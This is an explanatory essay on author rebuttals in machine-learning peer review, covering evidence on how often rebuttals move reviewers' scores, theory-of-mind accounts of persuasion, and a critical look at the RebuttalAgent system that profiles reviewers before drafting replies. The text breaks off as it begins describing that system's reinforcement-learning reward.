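# Persuasion by Language Models in Contested Written Exchanges: Peer Review Rebuttals and the Modelling of a Reader's Mind

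## What is a contested written exchange, and what does it mean to model a reader's mind?

In a contested written exchange, one side tries to change the judgement of a reader who has raised objections or holds the opposite view. The clearest example is peer review at scientific conferences. Researchers submit a paper, anonymous reviewers criticise it, and the researchers write a reply, called a rebuttal, hoping to improve the reviewers' opinion of the paper before the conference accepts or rejects it. Arguments on online debate forums and consumers' complaints to companies follow much the same pattern.

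Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write these replies. Some systems first infer what the reader believes and cares about, then fit the argument to that guess. Psychologists call the human version of this ability theory of mind. Whether such systems really have it and whether it makes their replies persuasive are separate open questions.

### How peer review works

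Machine learning researchers publish much of their work at large annual conferences, such as the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). For ICML 2026, authors had until January 28 to submit full papers. Reviewers, who are also researchers, looked through the abstracts and bid on the papers they felt interested in and qualified to judge. The organisers then assigned the papers, and reviews were due on March 12.

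In an ICML review, the reviewer summarises the paper, sets out its strengths and weaknesses, asks the authors questions, and rates soundness, presentation, significance and originality from 1 to 4. The reviewer also gives an overall recommendation from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). A 3 is a "weak reject", for a paper whose weaknesses outweigh its clear merits, and a 4 is a "weak accept". Reviewers state their confidence from 1 (an educated guess) to 5 (certain, having checked the details carefully). A 2 means that the reviewer quite likely failed to understand central parts of the paper.

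The authors then read the reviews and respond. The format varies widely between conferences. ICML allows three turns of 5,000 characters each: the rebuttal, a follow-up from the reviewer and a follow-up from the authors. NeurIPS (2026), the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, gives authors 10,000 characters per review, in which they may report new results, but they may not submit a revised paper. ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, lets authors revise the paper itself during two weeks of public discussion. CoRL, the Conference on Robot Learning, limits authors to one page, including references, and allows no replies to individual reviewers (*New this year*, 2026).

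After that, the reviewers go on discussing the paper with the area chair, a researcher who oversees its review, but the authors can no longer take part or see what is written. For its 2027 conference, ICLR set aside three weeks for this private stage, longer than the public one. Reviewers can revise their assessments, and at ICML each must explain in a final justification whether the rebuttal addressed their main concerns. Area chairs then weigh the reviews and recommend a decision. At NeurIPS they make the initial decisions together with senior area chairs, and they rarely overrule reviewers who all agree.

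### Why a rebuttal is an odd kind of argument

In a peer review rebuttal, authors write to the reviewer who made the objections, and that reviewer decides whether the reply has answered them. In a courtroom or a staged debate, the two sides address a third party instead. A reviewer who raises a score is often conceding that the original assessment was too harsh or rested on a misunderstanding. The area chair, a second reader with more say over the outcome, makes authors a little less dependent on persuading the reviewer, but much of the chair's job is to synthesise what the reviewers wrote.

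Each side also knows things the other doesn't. The authors know their own work better than the reviewer does. ICML's confidence scale more or less reflects this, since every level from 3 down includes a statement that the reviewer did not carefully check the mathematics or other details. The rules for rebuttals can widen the gap. Authors at NeurIPS may report new results, but they cannot attach files, and they can link to code only if a reviewer asked for it. So when authors say they have now run a missing experiment and it came out well, the reviewer mostly has to take their word for it.

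Authors know very little about the reviewer. *Dancing in Chains* (He, Lyu and Fung, 2026), which introduced the reviewer-profiling system RebuttalAgent, describes rebuttal as a game of incomplete information. Authors have to persuade someone without knowing what that person knows, which biases the person has, or what effects their own replies will have. For example, a reviewer who complains that a paper's novelty is limited might have a very similar older paper in mind, or might have skimmed the introduction. These cases call for quite different replies, and the text of the review may not reveal which reply is right.

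Conference organisers can reduce this uncertainty. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) announced a pilot in which area chairs write a short assessment before the authors respond. In the most common case, the chair lists the critical concerns, such as a possibly incorrect proof or a missing comparison with an existing method, and the authors need not worry about the rest. If everyone agrees that a paper has deep flaws, the chair asks only whether the reviewers have grossly misread it, and warns the authors that pointing to further strengths will not help. Authors therefore learn which objections matter, but they still have to guess why a reviewer holds them and what would change the reviewer's mind.

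### Theory of mind, and two ways to have it

Theory of mind is the ability to represent what another agent believes, knows and wants, and to use this to explain or predict its behaviour. The classic test, which dates from the 1980s, is a story about a girl named Sally. Sally puts her marble in a basket, and while she is not looking, someone moves it to a box. The tester then asks a child where Sally will look for the marble. The right answer is the basket, because Sally believes the marble is still there. A child who answers "the box" has given the marble's actual location instead of working from Sally's belief.

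A child can pass this test without attributing any belief to Sally. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, point out that it is enough to apply the rule of thumb that people look for things where they last saw them. They call this kind of prediction, which relies on learned links between cues and behaviour, associative theory of mind. Causal theory of mind means understanding mental states as the causes of behaviour. The test also requires the child only to predict what Sally will do, not to influence her.

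Psychologists have mostly studied theory of mind as a way for observers to predict what people will do. Ho, Saxe and Cushman (2022), in *Planning with Theory of Mind*, compare this to treating a theory of cooking as a tool for guessing what will come out of the kitchen, when its more obvious use is to cook. People also use their understanding of minds to change what others think and do, and Ho and colleagues argue that this is more demanding than prediction.

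Their main example concerns Harold, who wants lunch from a Lebanese food truck. He saw the truck in the north lot this morning, but it has since moved to the south lot. His friend Grace can predict that he will go north. She could do this by reasoning from his belief and his desire, or just from having noticed over the years that he goes wherever he last saw the truck.

Now suppose Grace wants Harold to find his lunch. She might have observed that he uses the south door only when the truck is in the south lot, which is a very strong correlation. But urging him to use the south door would achieve nothing, because he would walk out and turn north, still holding his false belief. If Grace has a causal picture of Harold's mind, she can see that she needs to change that belief, and she can tell him to look out of the south window, from which the truck is in plain view.

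In a harder version, Grace wants to send Harold to the truck without tipping off their officemate Luke. She tells Harold, where Luke can hear, that there are free t-shirts in the south lot. Both men believe her, but only Harold wants a t-shirt, so only Harold goes. Grace would be very unlikely to come up with this plan just from observing past lunches. It works because an action requires both a belief and a desire. In *How to Change a Mind*, Wu, Schulz and Saxe use this point to predict that people have to instill both when they intervene on each other.

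Moore and colleagues use the term "planning theory of mind" for this use of causal theory of mind to plan interventions on another person during an interaction. The difference applies fairly directly to rebuttals, where a spectator predicts whether a reviewer will raise the score and a planner works out which reply would cause the reviewer to raise it. As with Grace's south door, a pattern that helps the spectator can mislead the planner. Suppose rebuttals that thank the reviewer warmly tend to precede higher scores. Perhaps authors write warmly when the reviews were mild to begin with, in which case adding thanks to a reply to a hostile review will not raise the score. Rebuttals also have an equivalent of Luke, since NeurIPS asks reviewers to read the authors' responses to all the reviews of a paper, so an argument that suits one reviewer will also reach others who want something else.

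There is a further way to influence people, and it involves no model of them at all. If Harold smiles whenever Grace uses a certain turn of phrase, she may come to use it more often, simply because it has paid off. Ho and colleagues call this habit, and they think it plausibly underlies a large proportion of the ways in which people affect one another in daily life. Planning takes more effort and is most useful when the goal or the situation is new. This matters for judging a persuader, human or machine. Habits and stock arguments can work very well, so success at persuasion is weak evidence that the persuader has modelled anybody's mind. (Moore and colleagues built a game, MindGames, to pull the two apart.)

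### Valid, well presented, persuasive

A reply is valid if its claims are true and answer the objection, well presented if it is clear, organised and courteous, and persuasive if it moves the reader's judgement. These qualities often go together, but not always. Suppose a reviewer says a proof skips a case. The authors might supply the missing case correctly, but in a paragraph so dense that the reviewer gives up on it. Or they might claim, tidily and confidently but wrongly, that an earlier lemma already covers the case, and a reviewer with a confidence of 2 might well accept that.

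Validity, presentation and persuasiveness each need their own measurement. Checking validity requires going back to the paper and working through the claim. Presentation is easier to measure, since a competent reader can rate it from the reply alone. Persuasiveness is an effect on a reader, so measuring it properly requires recording a reader's judgement before and after they read the reply. A higher score after a rebuttal is direct evidence that the reviewer changed their mind, but only indirect evidence that the rebuttal was right. It is not perfect evidence of persuasion either, because the reviewer may have changed the score after talking to other reviewers. ICML reviewers score a paper's soundness and presentation separately, but the review form has no such split for the rebuttal. He and colleagues ask for a reply that is convincing, takes account of the reviewer's assumptions and misunderstandings,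 and is grounded in the manuscript, and they acknowledge that these goals compete.

The standard psychological account of when valid arguments win because they are valid is the Elaboration Likelihood Model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s. "Elaboration" means how much thought a person gives to a message. A person who is both motivated and able to think about the message weighs its content, which is the central route to persuasion. A person who lacks the motivation or the ability relies on surface cues, such as the credibility of the source or the polish of the text, which is the peripheral route. The routes are the ends of a continuum, which slides by Petty show running from low to high thinking (National Cancer Institute, 2020). At the high end, people treat information as evidence and ask whether it is relevant and valid.

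Motivation depends partly on personal stakes. In one experiment, researchers told undergraduates about a new exam policy that would begin in either one year or ten, and gave them strong or weak arguments for it. The students the policy would affect thought harder about it. Ability depends on knowledge, time and freedom from distraction. The model predicts that distraction makes strong arguments less persuasive and weak arguments more so, because distracted readers are worse at telling them apart. It also predicts that attitudes changed through the central route last longer and hold up better against counterarguments.

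Peer review presupposes readers on the central route. Some reviewers surely take it, but not all have the time or motivation. ICLR requires anyone with three or more submissions to review at least six papers, and NeurIPS reserves the right to reject the papers of grossly negligent reviewers. A tired reviewer with an unfamiliar paper seems likely to take the peripheral route. The same feature of a rebuttal can also persuade by either route. A reviewer might study five new experiments as evidence, or just count them and take the number as a sign of diligence.

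The Elaboration Likelihood Model describes the target of persuasion, while theory of mind is an ability of the persuader. Moore and colleagues connect the two by hypothesizing that tailoring, or choosing arguments to fit a particular target, should help more when the target thinks carefully. This is plausible, though a good stock argument can persuade a careful reader too. If most readers rely on surface cues, a persuader could do well with very little understanding of those readers.

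### How a language model learns to persuade

Developers can give a language model a skill such as rebuttal writing in two main ways. Supervised fine-tuning trains an existing model further on example inputs paired with the outputs it should produce, so that it learns to imitate those outputs. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, each receives a numerical reward, and training makes outputs with high rewards more likely. The reward often comes from a model judge, a language model that scores texts in place of human raters.

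A model trained with this kind of reinforcement learning resembles Grace with her turn of phrase. It may earn high rewards because it has learned something about how reviewers think, or because it has picked up wording that tends to score well, and we can't tell which from the rewards alone. High rewards also don't guarantee that the replies are correct. If the judge gives higher scores to polished replies whether or not they are correct, training will make the replies more polished.

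## How often does a rebuttal change a human reviewer's score?

A rebuttal usually doesn't change a reviewer's score. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) compares reviewers' scores before and after the rebuttal period at ICLR in 2024 and 2025. Reviewers left 81% of scores unchanged in 2024 and 75% in 2025. They raised 17% in 2024 and 23% in 2025, and lowered about 1% each year.

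ICLR publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers, but a reviewer's new score overwrites the old one. Kargaran and colleagues therefore saved the scores when the reviews came out, which gave them before-and-after scores for about 73,000 reviews. The scale in 2024 and 2025 was 1, 3, 5, 6, 8, 10, where 5 meant just below the acceptance threshold, 6 just above it and 8 a clear accept. The most common change was from 5 to 6, followed by 6 to 8 and 3 to 5. Because most papers had four reviews, a paper's average score was much more likely to rise than any single score. The average rose for 42% of papers in 2024 and 51% in 2025.

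The rate also depends on which papers one counts. In *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) used the same records but excluded withdrawn papers, and found that reviewers raised 21.5% of scores in 2024 and 30% in 2025. For 2023, using a different archive, they found 17%. Reviewers may be getting easier to persuade, or more of them may just be joining the discussion. In Kargaran and colleagues' data, the share who did so rose from 40% in 2024 to 51% in 2025.

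Lu (2026), in *From peer review nuances to best practices*, found a similar rate at EMNLP, a large conference on language processing, where 29.7% of 3,006 reviews in 2025 ended with a different overall score. Most changes were only half a point, but about two thirds of those fell at a boundary between recommendations, where they could matter. Older figures are lower. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, cite changes in 9.8% of reviews at NeurIPS 2016 and 13% of scores at the 2018 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). These conferences use different scales and rules, so the figures can't be read as a clear trend.

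### What a higher score is worth

A one-step rise can determine whether a paper is accepted, because many papers score close to the acceptance threshold. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) models ICLR 2026 as accepting the papers with the highest average scores. In that model, about 30% of decisions would flip if one randomly chosen reviewer of each paper changed their score by one step.

In 2025, ICLR accepted 55.7% of the papers whose average score had risen and 7.8% of those whose average had stayed the same. (For 2024 the figures were 57.6% and 12.4%.) This comparison makes rebuttals look more effective than they are, because the papers whose averages rose had started almost a point higher (5.21 against 4.30 in 2025), and authors withdrew many of the papers whose averages didn't change. Arbuzov and colleagues make a fairer comparison for 2023, among papers that began with an average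 between 5.25 and 5.75. Accepted papers had gained 0.69 points on average, and rejected papers had gained 0.10.

Kargaran and colleagues ranked all the papers by average score before and after rebuttal. Nearly 20% of those in the top 30% beforehand had dropped out of it afterwards. Since ICLR accepted a little over 30% of papers in those years, they estimate that about a fifth of accepted papers benefited from a raised score. This is an approximation, because area chairs don't decide strictly by rank. The turnover also depends on the acceptance rate, and would be about half as large if the conference accepted 50% of papers.

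Places are limited, so each paper that gains a place displaces another. If every author became more persuasive and every score rose by the same amount, the ranking would not change. A tool for writing persuasive rebuttals is therefore most useful to authors whose competitors don't have one.

### Which scores rise

Arbuzov and colleagues sorted the scores by how far each stood from the average of the paper's other reviews. The pattern is lopsided.

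| Where the score stood among the paper's other reviews | Reviewers raised it, 2024 | Reviewers raised it, 2025 | Reviewers lowered it, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 2.5 points below | 43% | 51% | 0.6% |
| About 2 below | 34% | 43% | 0.5% |
| About 1 below | 29% | 40% | 0.8% |
| Level | 24% | 35% | 1.1% |
| About 1 above | 14% | 22% | 1.6% |
| About 2 above | 6% | 10% | 2.7% |
| At least 2.5 above | 1% | 1.5% | 5.1% |

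The most promising target for a rebuttal is a lone low review, which Arbuzov and colleagues define as one that scores the paper at least two points below every other review, when the others are within two points of each other. About three in ten papers that stayed under consideration had one. The reviewer raised the low score in 40% of cases in 2024 and 49% in 2025. ICLR accepted 53% of the papers whose lone low score rose and 19% of those whose lone low score didn't. Papers that started with a lone low review were also accepted slightly more often than their initial average would suggest (35%, against 29% of papers with the same average and no lone low review).

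The text of a review also helps predict whether its score will rise. Louis, Vanleke and colleagues (2026), in *Rebuttals Move Peer-Review Scores, but Initial-Review Structure Bounds the Movement*, had a language model guess the scores of ICLR reviews from their text alone. Reviewers later raised their scores 31.9% of the time when the model's guess was higher than the real score, and 8.3% of the time when it was lower. Reviewers who write a fairly kind review but give a harsh score seem already inclined to raise it.

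Louis and colleagues then measured how well a model could predict score movement with and without seeing the exchange between author and reviewer. They report the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen case of movement above a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On 6,705 cases, the initial reviews alone gave an AUC of 0.747, and adding the exchange raised it to 0.804, so most of the model's predictive power came from the initial reviews. In *What makes a successful rebuttal in computer science conferences?*, Huang and colleagues (2023) had earlier built a model for ICLR 2022 that combined four groups of factors and reached an AUC of 0.774.

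The models measure how much the differences between existing rebuttals help to explain the differences in outcome, so this result doesn't set a limit on what any rebuttal could do. If nearly all authors write competent replies, the replies will explain little of the difference in outcomes, however much they matter. These data also can't show the effect of a much better kind of rebuttal that nobody has yet written.

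### Which replies go with a rise

Kargaran and colleagues had GPT-4o label the strategies in authors' replies for a sample of 4,000 papers. They then used a regression to estimate how strongly each feature was associated with a score increase, holding the others fixed. Clarifications backed by evidence were positively associated with an increase (a coefficient of +0.23), and generic or vague defences were negatively associated with one (−0.29). Features that authors can't control had stronger associations. The reviewer's own initial score had a coefficient of −1.01, meaning that low scores were much more likely to rise, and the average of the other reviewers' scores had one of +0.55. The strategy estimates were also less stable. Over ten runs, the coefficient for vague defences had a standard deviation of 0.15, compared with 0.03 for the initial score.

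Agreeing or disagreeing without giving an argument was associated with score rises (+0.19), while explaining details of the method was negatively associated with them (−0.15). This is probably because authors write "agreed, fixed" when an objection is small and go into the details of the method when the reviewer has found something hard to answer, not because reviewers dislike explanations. Promises of future work were very slightly associated with rises (+0.09), although authors leave about a quarter of their rebuttal promises unfulfilled, according to an audit that *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes.

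Louis and colleagues looked for patterns in a similar way, using 44 features of the exchanges. Of these, 23 held up when they switched to another model and another year's data, and most of those 23 were ways for a rebuttal to fail. This fits the results for vague defences, and the evidence on how rebuttals fail is better than the evidence on how they succeed.

The timing and length of replies also correlate with outcomes. In 2025, nearly a third of authors' first messages sent in the middle of the rebuttal period preceded a raised score, a larger share than for very early or very late ones. Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, found that the speed and length of replies predict acceptance for papers with low or borderline scores, but not for papers with high ones. They suggest that quick, substantial replies can save a paper at risk of rejection. But authors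 who already have the missing experiment can reply both quickly and at length, so the experiment itself may explain the acceptance.

Journals offer another way to study persuasion, because their reviewers read the revised paper and write again. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demanding peer review is associated with higher impact in published science*, used a language model to split the review files of 8,000 papers in *Nature Communications* into separate objections and replies. They counted a persuasion success whenever an objection did not come back in a later round. By this measure, authors were most successful when answering requests for extra references and complaints about presentation.

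Those are also the objections that authors usually settle by doing what the reviewer asked. When a reviewer wants a citation and the authors add it, the objection disappears because the authors gave way. Authors pushed back most on criticism of a paper's novelty or contribution, where settling the objection depends more on persuading the reviewer. A reviewer might also drop a point out of fatigue. Jiang and colleagues call the measure a proxy and note that their sample contains only published papers, so it leaves out the cases in which authors failed to persuade anyone.

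### Why the wording may not be the cause

None of these studies shows that a better-worded reply would have raised a score. Kargaran and colleagues say that their results are correlational, and there are several other explanations for the same patterns.

One problem is that better papers get better rebuttals. Authors can give an evidence-backed clarification only if they have the evidence, and a weak paper's authors may have only a vague defence to offer. Yang, Wei and Pei (2025), in *Paper Copilot*, found that scores at ICLR 2025 rose most for the papers that received the highest honours, and hardly at all for rejected or withdrawn ones. (This is partly circular, since a paper needs high final scores to win those honours.) Even a simple comparison of scores with and without replies has this problem. Arbuzov and colleagues cite figures from Louis and colleagues showing that reviewers raised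 27.0% of scores when the authors replied and 2.7% when they didn't. But authors often give up on papers that have no chance. In 2025 they withdrew more than half of the lowest-scoring tenth, so the group without replies includes many papers that no reply would have saved.

Low scores also have more room to rise. A harsh score is sometimes bad luck, from a reviewer who was tired or missed a paragraph, and a second look tends to bring it closer to the others whatever the authors write.

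Gao, Eger and colleagues (2019), in *Does My Rebuttal Matter?*, studied ACL 2018 and found that author responses had a marginal influence, mostly on borderline papers. A reviewer's final score depended largely on their initial score and its distance from the other reviewers' scores. Gao and colleagues called this peer pressure but qualified the term in their *Additional Notes* to the paper, where they explain that area chairs often push for consensus when scores are far apart. They add that a reviewer may move because a colleague made a good point or just to fall in line, and historical data can't separate the two.

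At ICLR, the average gap between two reviewers' scores for the same paper shrank by 9 to 10% over the rebuttal period. It shrank by 41 to 48% for papers accepted as oral presentations and by 7% or less for rejected ones. Kargaran and colleagues also noticed many score changes, mostly increases, within an hour of the reviews' release. Hardly any authors could have written a rebuttal by then, but reviewers could already see each other's scores.

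Experiments on peer influence give mixed results. Liu and colleagues cite one in which 47% of reviewers changed their scores after seeing scores from other, fictitious reviewers. *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) found no evidence of herding at ICML 2020. If conformity alone explained the changes, reviewers with unusually high scores should lower them about as often as those with low scores raise them, but the table shows that they don't. Because a rebuttal only argues for the paper, honest changes of mind would produce this asymmetry, but so would a general reluctance to lower a score in public.

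Arbuzov and colleagues tested how much of the change in scores could be explained by each score's starting value and its distance from the other reviewers' scores. They simulated a conference in which each score changed the way real scores with the same starting value and a similar distance had changed, using no information about the paper or the rebuttal. For 2025, the simulated changes replaced 21% of the papers at the top of the ranking, compared with 26% for the real changes. They raised the correlation between two reviews of the same paper from 0.15 to 0.26, while the real changes raised it to 0.33. The simulation therefore reproduced most of the turnover and a good part of the increase in agreement. The rest could reflect several reviewers responding to the same good rebuttal or the same area chair comment.

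The replay also made the selection worse. Before the changes, 61.3% of the papers that the simulated conference selected were among the best 32% by quality, and afterwards only 57.7% were. Quality here means whatever independent reviewers of a paper would agree on. Real rebuttals may well do better, because they can carry new information, but the little evidence available doesn't suggest a large gain. In 2021, NeurIPS sent 882 papers through two independent committees, whose average scores correlated at 0.575 before rebuttal and discussion and at 0.586 afterwards.

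The order of events is also uncertain, because reviewers might raise a score once the discussion has made it clear that the paper will get in. The acceptance rates of 53% and 19% for papers with a lone low review fit equally well whether the raised score caused the acceptance or followed it, and Arbuzov and colleagues say they can't tell from their records which came first.

### Attempts to isolate the cause

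*How Effective is Your Rebuttal?*, a paper at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop on causality in science, applies causal representation learning to ICLR reviews, rebuttals and rating changes. These methods try to recover hidden variables from raw data, along with the causal links between them. Here the hidden variables are meant to match concepts that people recognise, such as clarity, directness and openness, and scores for these concepts guide the learning. The paper proves identifiability, which means that under certain assumptions the data are enough to determine the hidden variables. It reports that different rebuttal strategies affect different review criteria.

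This is a more serious attempt than a regression, but its conclusions depend on assumptions about the real review process that a proof of identifiability can't verify. If the strength of the authors' evidence affects both how directly they write and whether the reviewer gives way, a model that doesn't capture that strength could attribute its effect to directness.

A randomised experiment avoids this problem, but Liu and colleagues argue that nobody can run the one they wanted at a real conference, because experimenters can't control the quality of the papers or the strength of the rebuttals there. Instead, they asked 108 computer science researchers to review a fake paper whose main result appeared in an animated figure. Half of them saw the animation stuck on its first frame, which showed the method improving a rating from 2.21 to 2.23 on a five-point scale. After these participants submitted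 their reviews, the experimenter blamed a technical fault and had them reload the page to see the working figure, which showed an improvement to 2.63. The other half saw the working figure from the start.

Only 15 of the 54 participants who saw the correction (28%) raised their overall score, probably because most didn't think the better result justified a whole extra point, rather than out of stubbornness. The revised scores of all 54 averaged 5.91 out of 10, against 6.04 in the group that had seen the strong result all along, a difference well within chance. Reviewers therefore moved about as far as they should have, though with so few participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate tendency to stick to the first score. A reviewer who reads a convincing rebuttal and leaves the score alone has not necessarily ignored it.

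Twenty-two participants changed their score for the paper's evaluation, the part that the new figure concerned, and fewer changed their overall score. At ICLR 2025, by contrast, reviewers raised 10,728 overall scores but changed the soundness score in only 1,325 of those reviews. Perhaps they didn't bother to update the rest of the form, or perhaps many of them raised the overall score without changing their minds about the science.

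## How does a language model write a reply around a profile of the reviewer?

RebuttalAgent answers a review one comment at a time. For each comment, it finds the most relevant paragraphs of the paper, fills in a short form that profiles the reviewer, writes a plan, and then writes the reply. He and colleagues treat this profile as the system's theory of mind, and it is the main difference between RebuttalAgent and systems that plan a reply only from the evidence in the paper.

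### Answering the attitude behind a criticism

Earlier research on people who reject science contains a similar idea. In 2017 the psychologists Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding argued that opinions such as climate scepticism grow out of "attitude roots", including fears and world views. They recommended "jiu jitsu" persuasion, which means finding the root and offering an argument that fits it, much as the martial art uses an opponent's strength instead of resisting it.

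Purkayastha, Lauscher and Gurevych (2023), in *Exploring Jiu-Jitsu Argumentation for Writing Peer Review Rebuttals*, adapted this to peer review. They sorted critical sentences from ICLR reviews into 143 groups, first by attitude root, which was the quality the reviewer found lacking, such as clarity or substance, and then more finely by "theme", the part of the paper under criticism. For each group and each kind of response, such as conceding the criticism, rejecting it or reporting a fix, they searched real replies for a "canonical rebuttal", a sentence general enough to serve as a template for the whole group. They ended up with 302. To concede that a paper is hard to follow, authors can adapt a template to admit that their phrasing could have been better in a few places.

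Roots became less informative in the adaptation to peer review. A doubt about climate data might come from a fear of government control, which a persuader couldn't learn from the doubt alone. But when a reviewer complains that a paper is unclear, the "root" is clarity, which is just the subject of the complaint. Purkayastha and colleagues also didn't test whether their templates change reviewers' minds. They offered the templates as drafts for authors to refine, mainly to help junior researchers and non-native speakers of English.

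### From a review to a profile

RebuttalAgent first uses a language model to split the review into separate criticisms, leaving out praise and general remarks. He et al. checked 100 reviews by hand and found that about 98% of the extracted comments were complete and faithful to the reviewer's point.

The system then looks for the parts of the paper relevant to each comment. RebuttalAgent uses an embedding model, which turns text into a long list of numbers so that texts about similar things get similar lists. It compares the comment's list with the list for every paragraph of the paper and keeps the closest paragraphs. This takes little computation and is usually sensible, but a paragraph can resemble a comment without answering it. If a reviewer complains that the paper never defines a term, the closest paragraphs will probably be those that use the term without defining it. He and colleagues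 compared several ways of wording the search and dividing up the paper, but they scored the results with the same similarity measure the search uses, so the comparison doesn't measure how often the retrieved text contains an answer.

Next comes the profile. A language model fills in four fields for the whole review and further fields for each comment.

| Level | Field | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
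| Whole review | Stance | Accept, probably accept, borderline, probably reject, reject |
| Whole review | Attitude | Enthusiastic, constructive, neutral, sceptical, dismissive |
| Whole review | Dominant concern | Novelty and significance, soundness of the method, experimental rigour, presentation |
| Whole review | Expertise | Domain expert, generalist, unfamiliar with the topic |
| Single comment | Type | One of the same four concerns, with a subtype such as "incremental contribution" |
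| Single comment | Severity | Major (needs substantial work) or minor |

The four fields for the whole review allow 5 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 300 different profiles. If the review includes a rating, the model is instructed to refer to it when choosing the stance, so that part of the profile is not really inferred.

The form has fields for what the reviewer cares about and how they feel, but not for what they believe. In the food truck example, this would be like recording that Harold is hungry and a bit impatient, but not that he thinks the truck is in the north lot. Two reviewers who call a paper incremental for different reasons could therefore receive the same labels. The model may well guess at those reasons when it writes the plan, which is free text, but the form doesn't require it to.

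### A sceptical expert

The instructions for profiling include a sample review with the form already filled in. (This is an example for the model to imitate, so it shows what He and colleagues wanted and tells us nothing about how accurately the model profiles real reviewers.)

The imaginary reviewer finds the problem interesting, but the method seems to them like a small improvement on DINO and MoCo, two well-known methods for training image models without labelled data. Their main concern is the lack of tests with ResNet-101, a standard neural network, which makes the results hard to compare with other publications. They also complain that one figure has unclear axes and poor colours, and think the paper would be stronger if the method also worked on video.

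The completed form lists the reviewer's stance as "Probably Reject", attitude as "Skeptical", dominant concern as experimental rigour and expertise as "Domain Expert", each with a confidence of 10 out of 10. The first three follow fairly directly from the text. There is little evidence for "Domain Expert", because the reviewer only names some famous methods and a standard network, which many graduate students could do.

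The form then lists four comments. It labels the first two, on novelty and the missing comparison, as major, and the other two, on the figure and the request for video results, as minor. It gives the video request the type "Unrealistic/Unconstructive Comment", which is not among the types the same instructions allow. This is the only label in the sample that concerns whether the reviewer's comment is valid.

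In the next step, the model turns the profile and one comment into a strategy, a numbered list of actions. The sample doesn't include a strategy, but the profile could plausibly shape one. If an expert calls the method incremental, the plan might be to acknowledge that it builds on DINO and MoCo, name the one thing that neither of them does, and point to the result that depends on it. For a generalist with the same complaint, the reply might first have to explain what the older methods do. He et al. separate the steps so that the model decides how to respond before it starts writing. In the final step, the model writes the reply using the profile, the strategy and the retrieved paragraphs.

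### Two replies about sparse rewards

He and colleagues print two replies to the same reviewer comment, the first from a model working without the sequence of profile, strategy and response, and the second from a model using it. The comment concerns LatCo, a method that helps an artificial agent, such as a robot, plan ahead. LatCo uses collocation, searching directly for a good path through future situations and gradually improving it by following the slope (or gradient) of the expected reward. The reviewer points out that when rewards are sparse, so that the agent earns nothing until it reaches the goal, there is no slope to follow. A rival method that tries random actions would seem more likely to reach the goal by chance, so the reviewer asks why LatCo does better.

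In the reply without the sequence, the model writes that the learned reward function provides "a continuous signal for optimization" and cites the table of results. The reply doesn't explain where a slope would come from, so it more or less denies the objection without answering it.

In the other reply, the model concedes that the concern is valid and that a sparse reward may give no useful gradient. It then writes that LatCo passes the reward through a smooth function called softplus, which supposedly makes the reward landscape more continuous and lets the method exploit small gradients. The model also concedes that randomness helps the rival method, and cites the same table. This is better persuasion because it addresses the reviewer's reasoning and makes a specific technical claim, while the first reply offers only an assurance.

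Unfortunately, the mechanism doesn't do what the reply needs it to do. Softplus is the function $\ln(1+e^{r})$. If $r(x)$ is the learned reward in situation $x$, the slope after the transformation is

$$\frac{d}{dx}\ln\left(1+e^{r(x)}\right)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-r(x)}}\cdot r'(x)$$

The fraction lies between 0 and 1, so the transformation multiplies the original slope by a number smaller than one. Where the learned reward is flat, the transformed reward is flat too. Flipping the signs to make the result negative, as the reply describes, doesn't change this. LatCo may well work for some other reason, and the learned reward may already have had some slope, but softplus can't have created it. An expert reviewer might notice this, but one who had only skimmed the method might raise the score.

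The example also can't show that the profile improved the reply, because the whole sequence of steps behind the two replies differs, not just the profile. Nothing in the second reply obviously depends on the reviewer's stance, attitude or expertise. A plan such as "concede the point, then explain the mechanism" could have produced it without a profile.

### Learning from stronger models

RebuttalAgent is a version of Qwen3-8B, a small open model with about eight billion parameters. To train it, He and colleagues started from Re², a public collection of papers, reviews and authors' replies. They used GPT-4.1 to split the reviews into more than 200,000 pairs of comment and reply, and selected about 70,000, mostly to balance the types of comment. Several stronger models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, then wrote an analysis of the reviewer, a strategy and a new reply for each comment. Supervised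 fine-tuning on these examples taught Qwen3-8B to produce all three in order.

The profiles in the training data are therefore other models' guesses. Nobody asked the reviewers what they had been thinking, and He and colleagues do not report checking the guesses against the reviewers' later behaviour, although at least the guesses about stance could be tested that way. Fine-tuning on such data can at most teach a model to profile reviewers the way GPT-4.1 and Claude do.

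The training examples also seem likely to encourage RebuttalAgent, the smaller model, to invent facts. The stronger models that wrote the new replies had the real authors' reply to the comment, and He and colleagues wanted them to draw on it for facts as well as phrasing. RebuttalAgent gets only the review, the comment and an extract from the paper, both in training and in use. Suppose a new reply repeated the real authors' statement that their method took six hours to train, and the paper didn't give this figure. The example would then teach RebuttalAgent to state a specific fact that appears nowhere in its input. He and colleagues don't measure how often this happens.

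To keep the model from learning to invent results, He and colleagues left out comments that could only be answered with new experiments, such as a request to compare the method with another one. A model can't run the experiment, and training it on replies that report results would teach it to make results up. They also wanted to concentrate on argument and persuasion. This is reasonable, but it excludes some of the objections that matter most. In the sample review, the sceptical expert's main complaint is a missing comparison, which is the sort of comment the training data leave out. The precaution was also not fully effective, since one of the published replies reports new experiments.

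### Reinforcement learning and the templated reply

After fine-tuning, RebuttalAgent goes through a round of reinforcement learning. For each comment the model writes five candidate outputs, and the reward for each is

$$R = 0.1\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{reasoning}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{response}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{diversity}}$$

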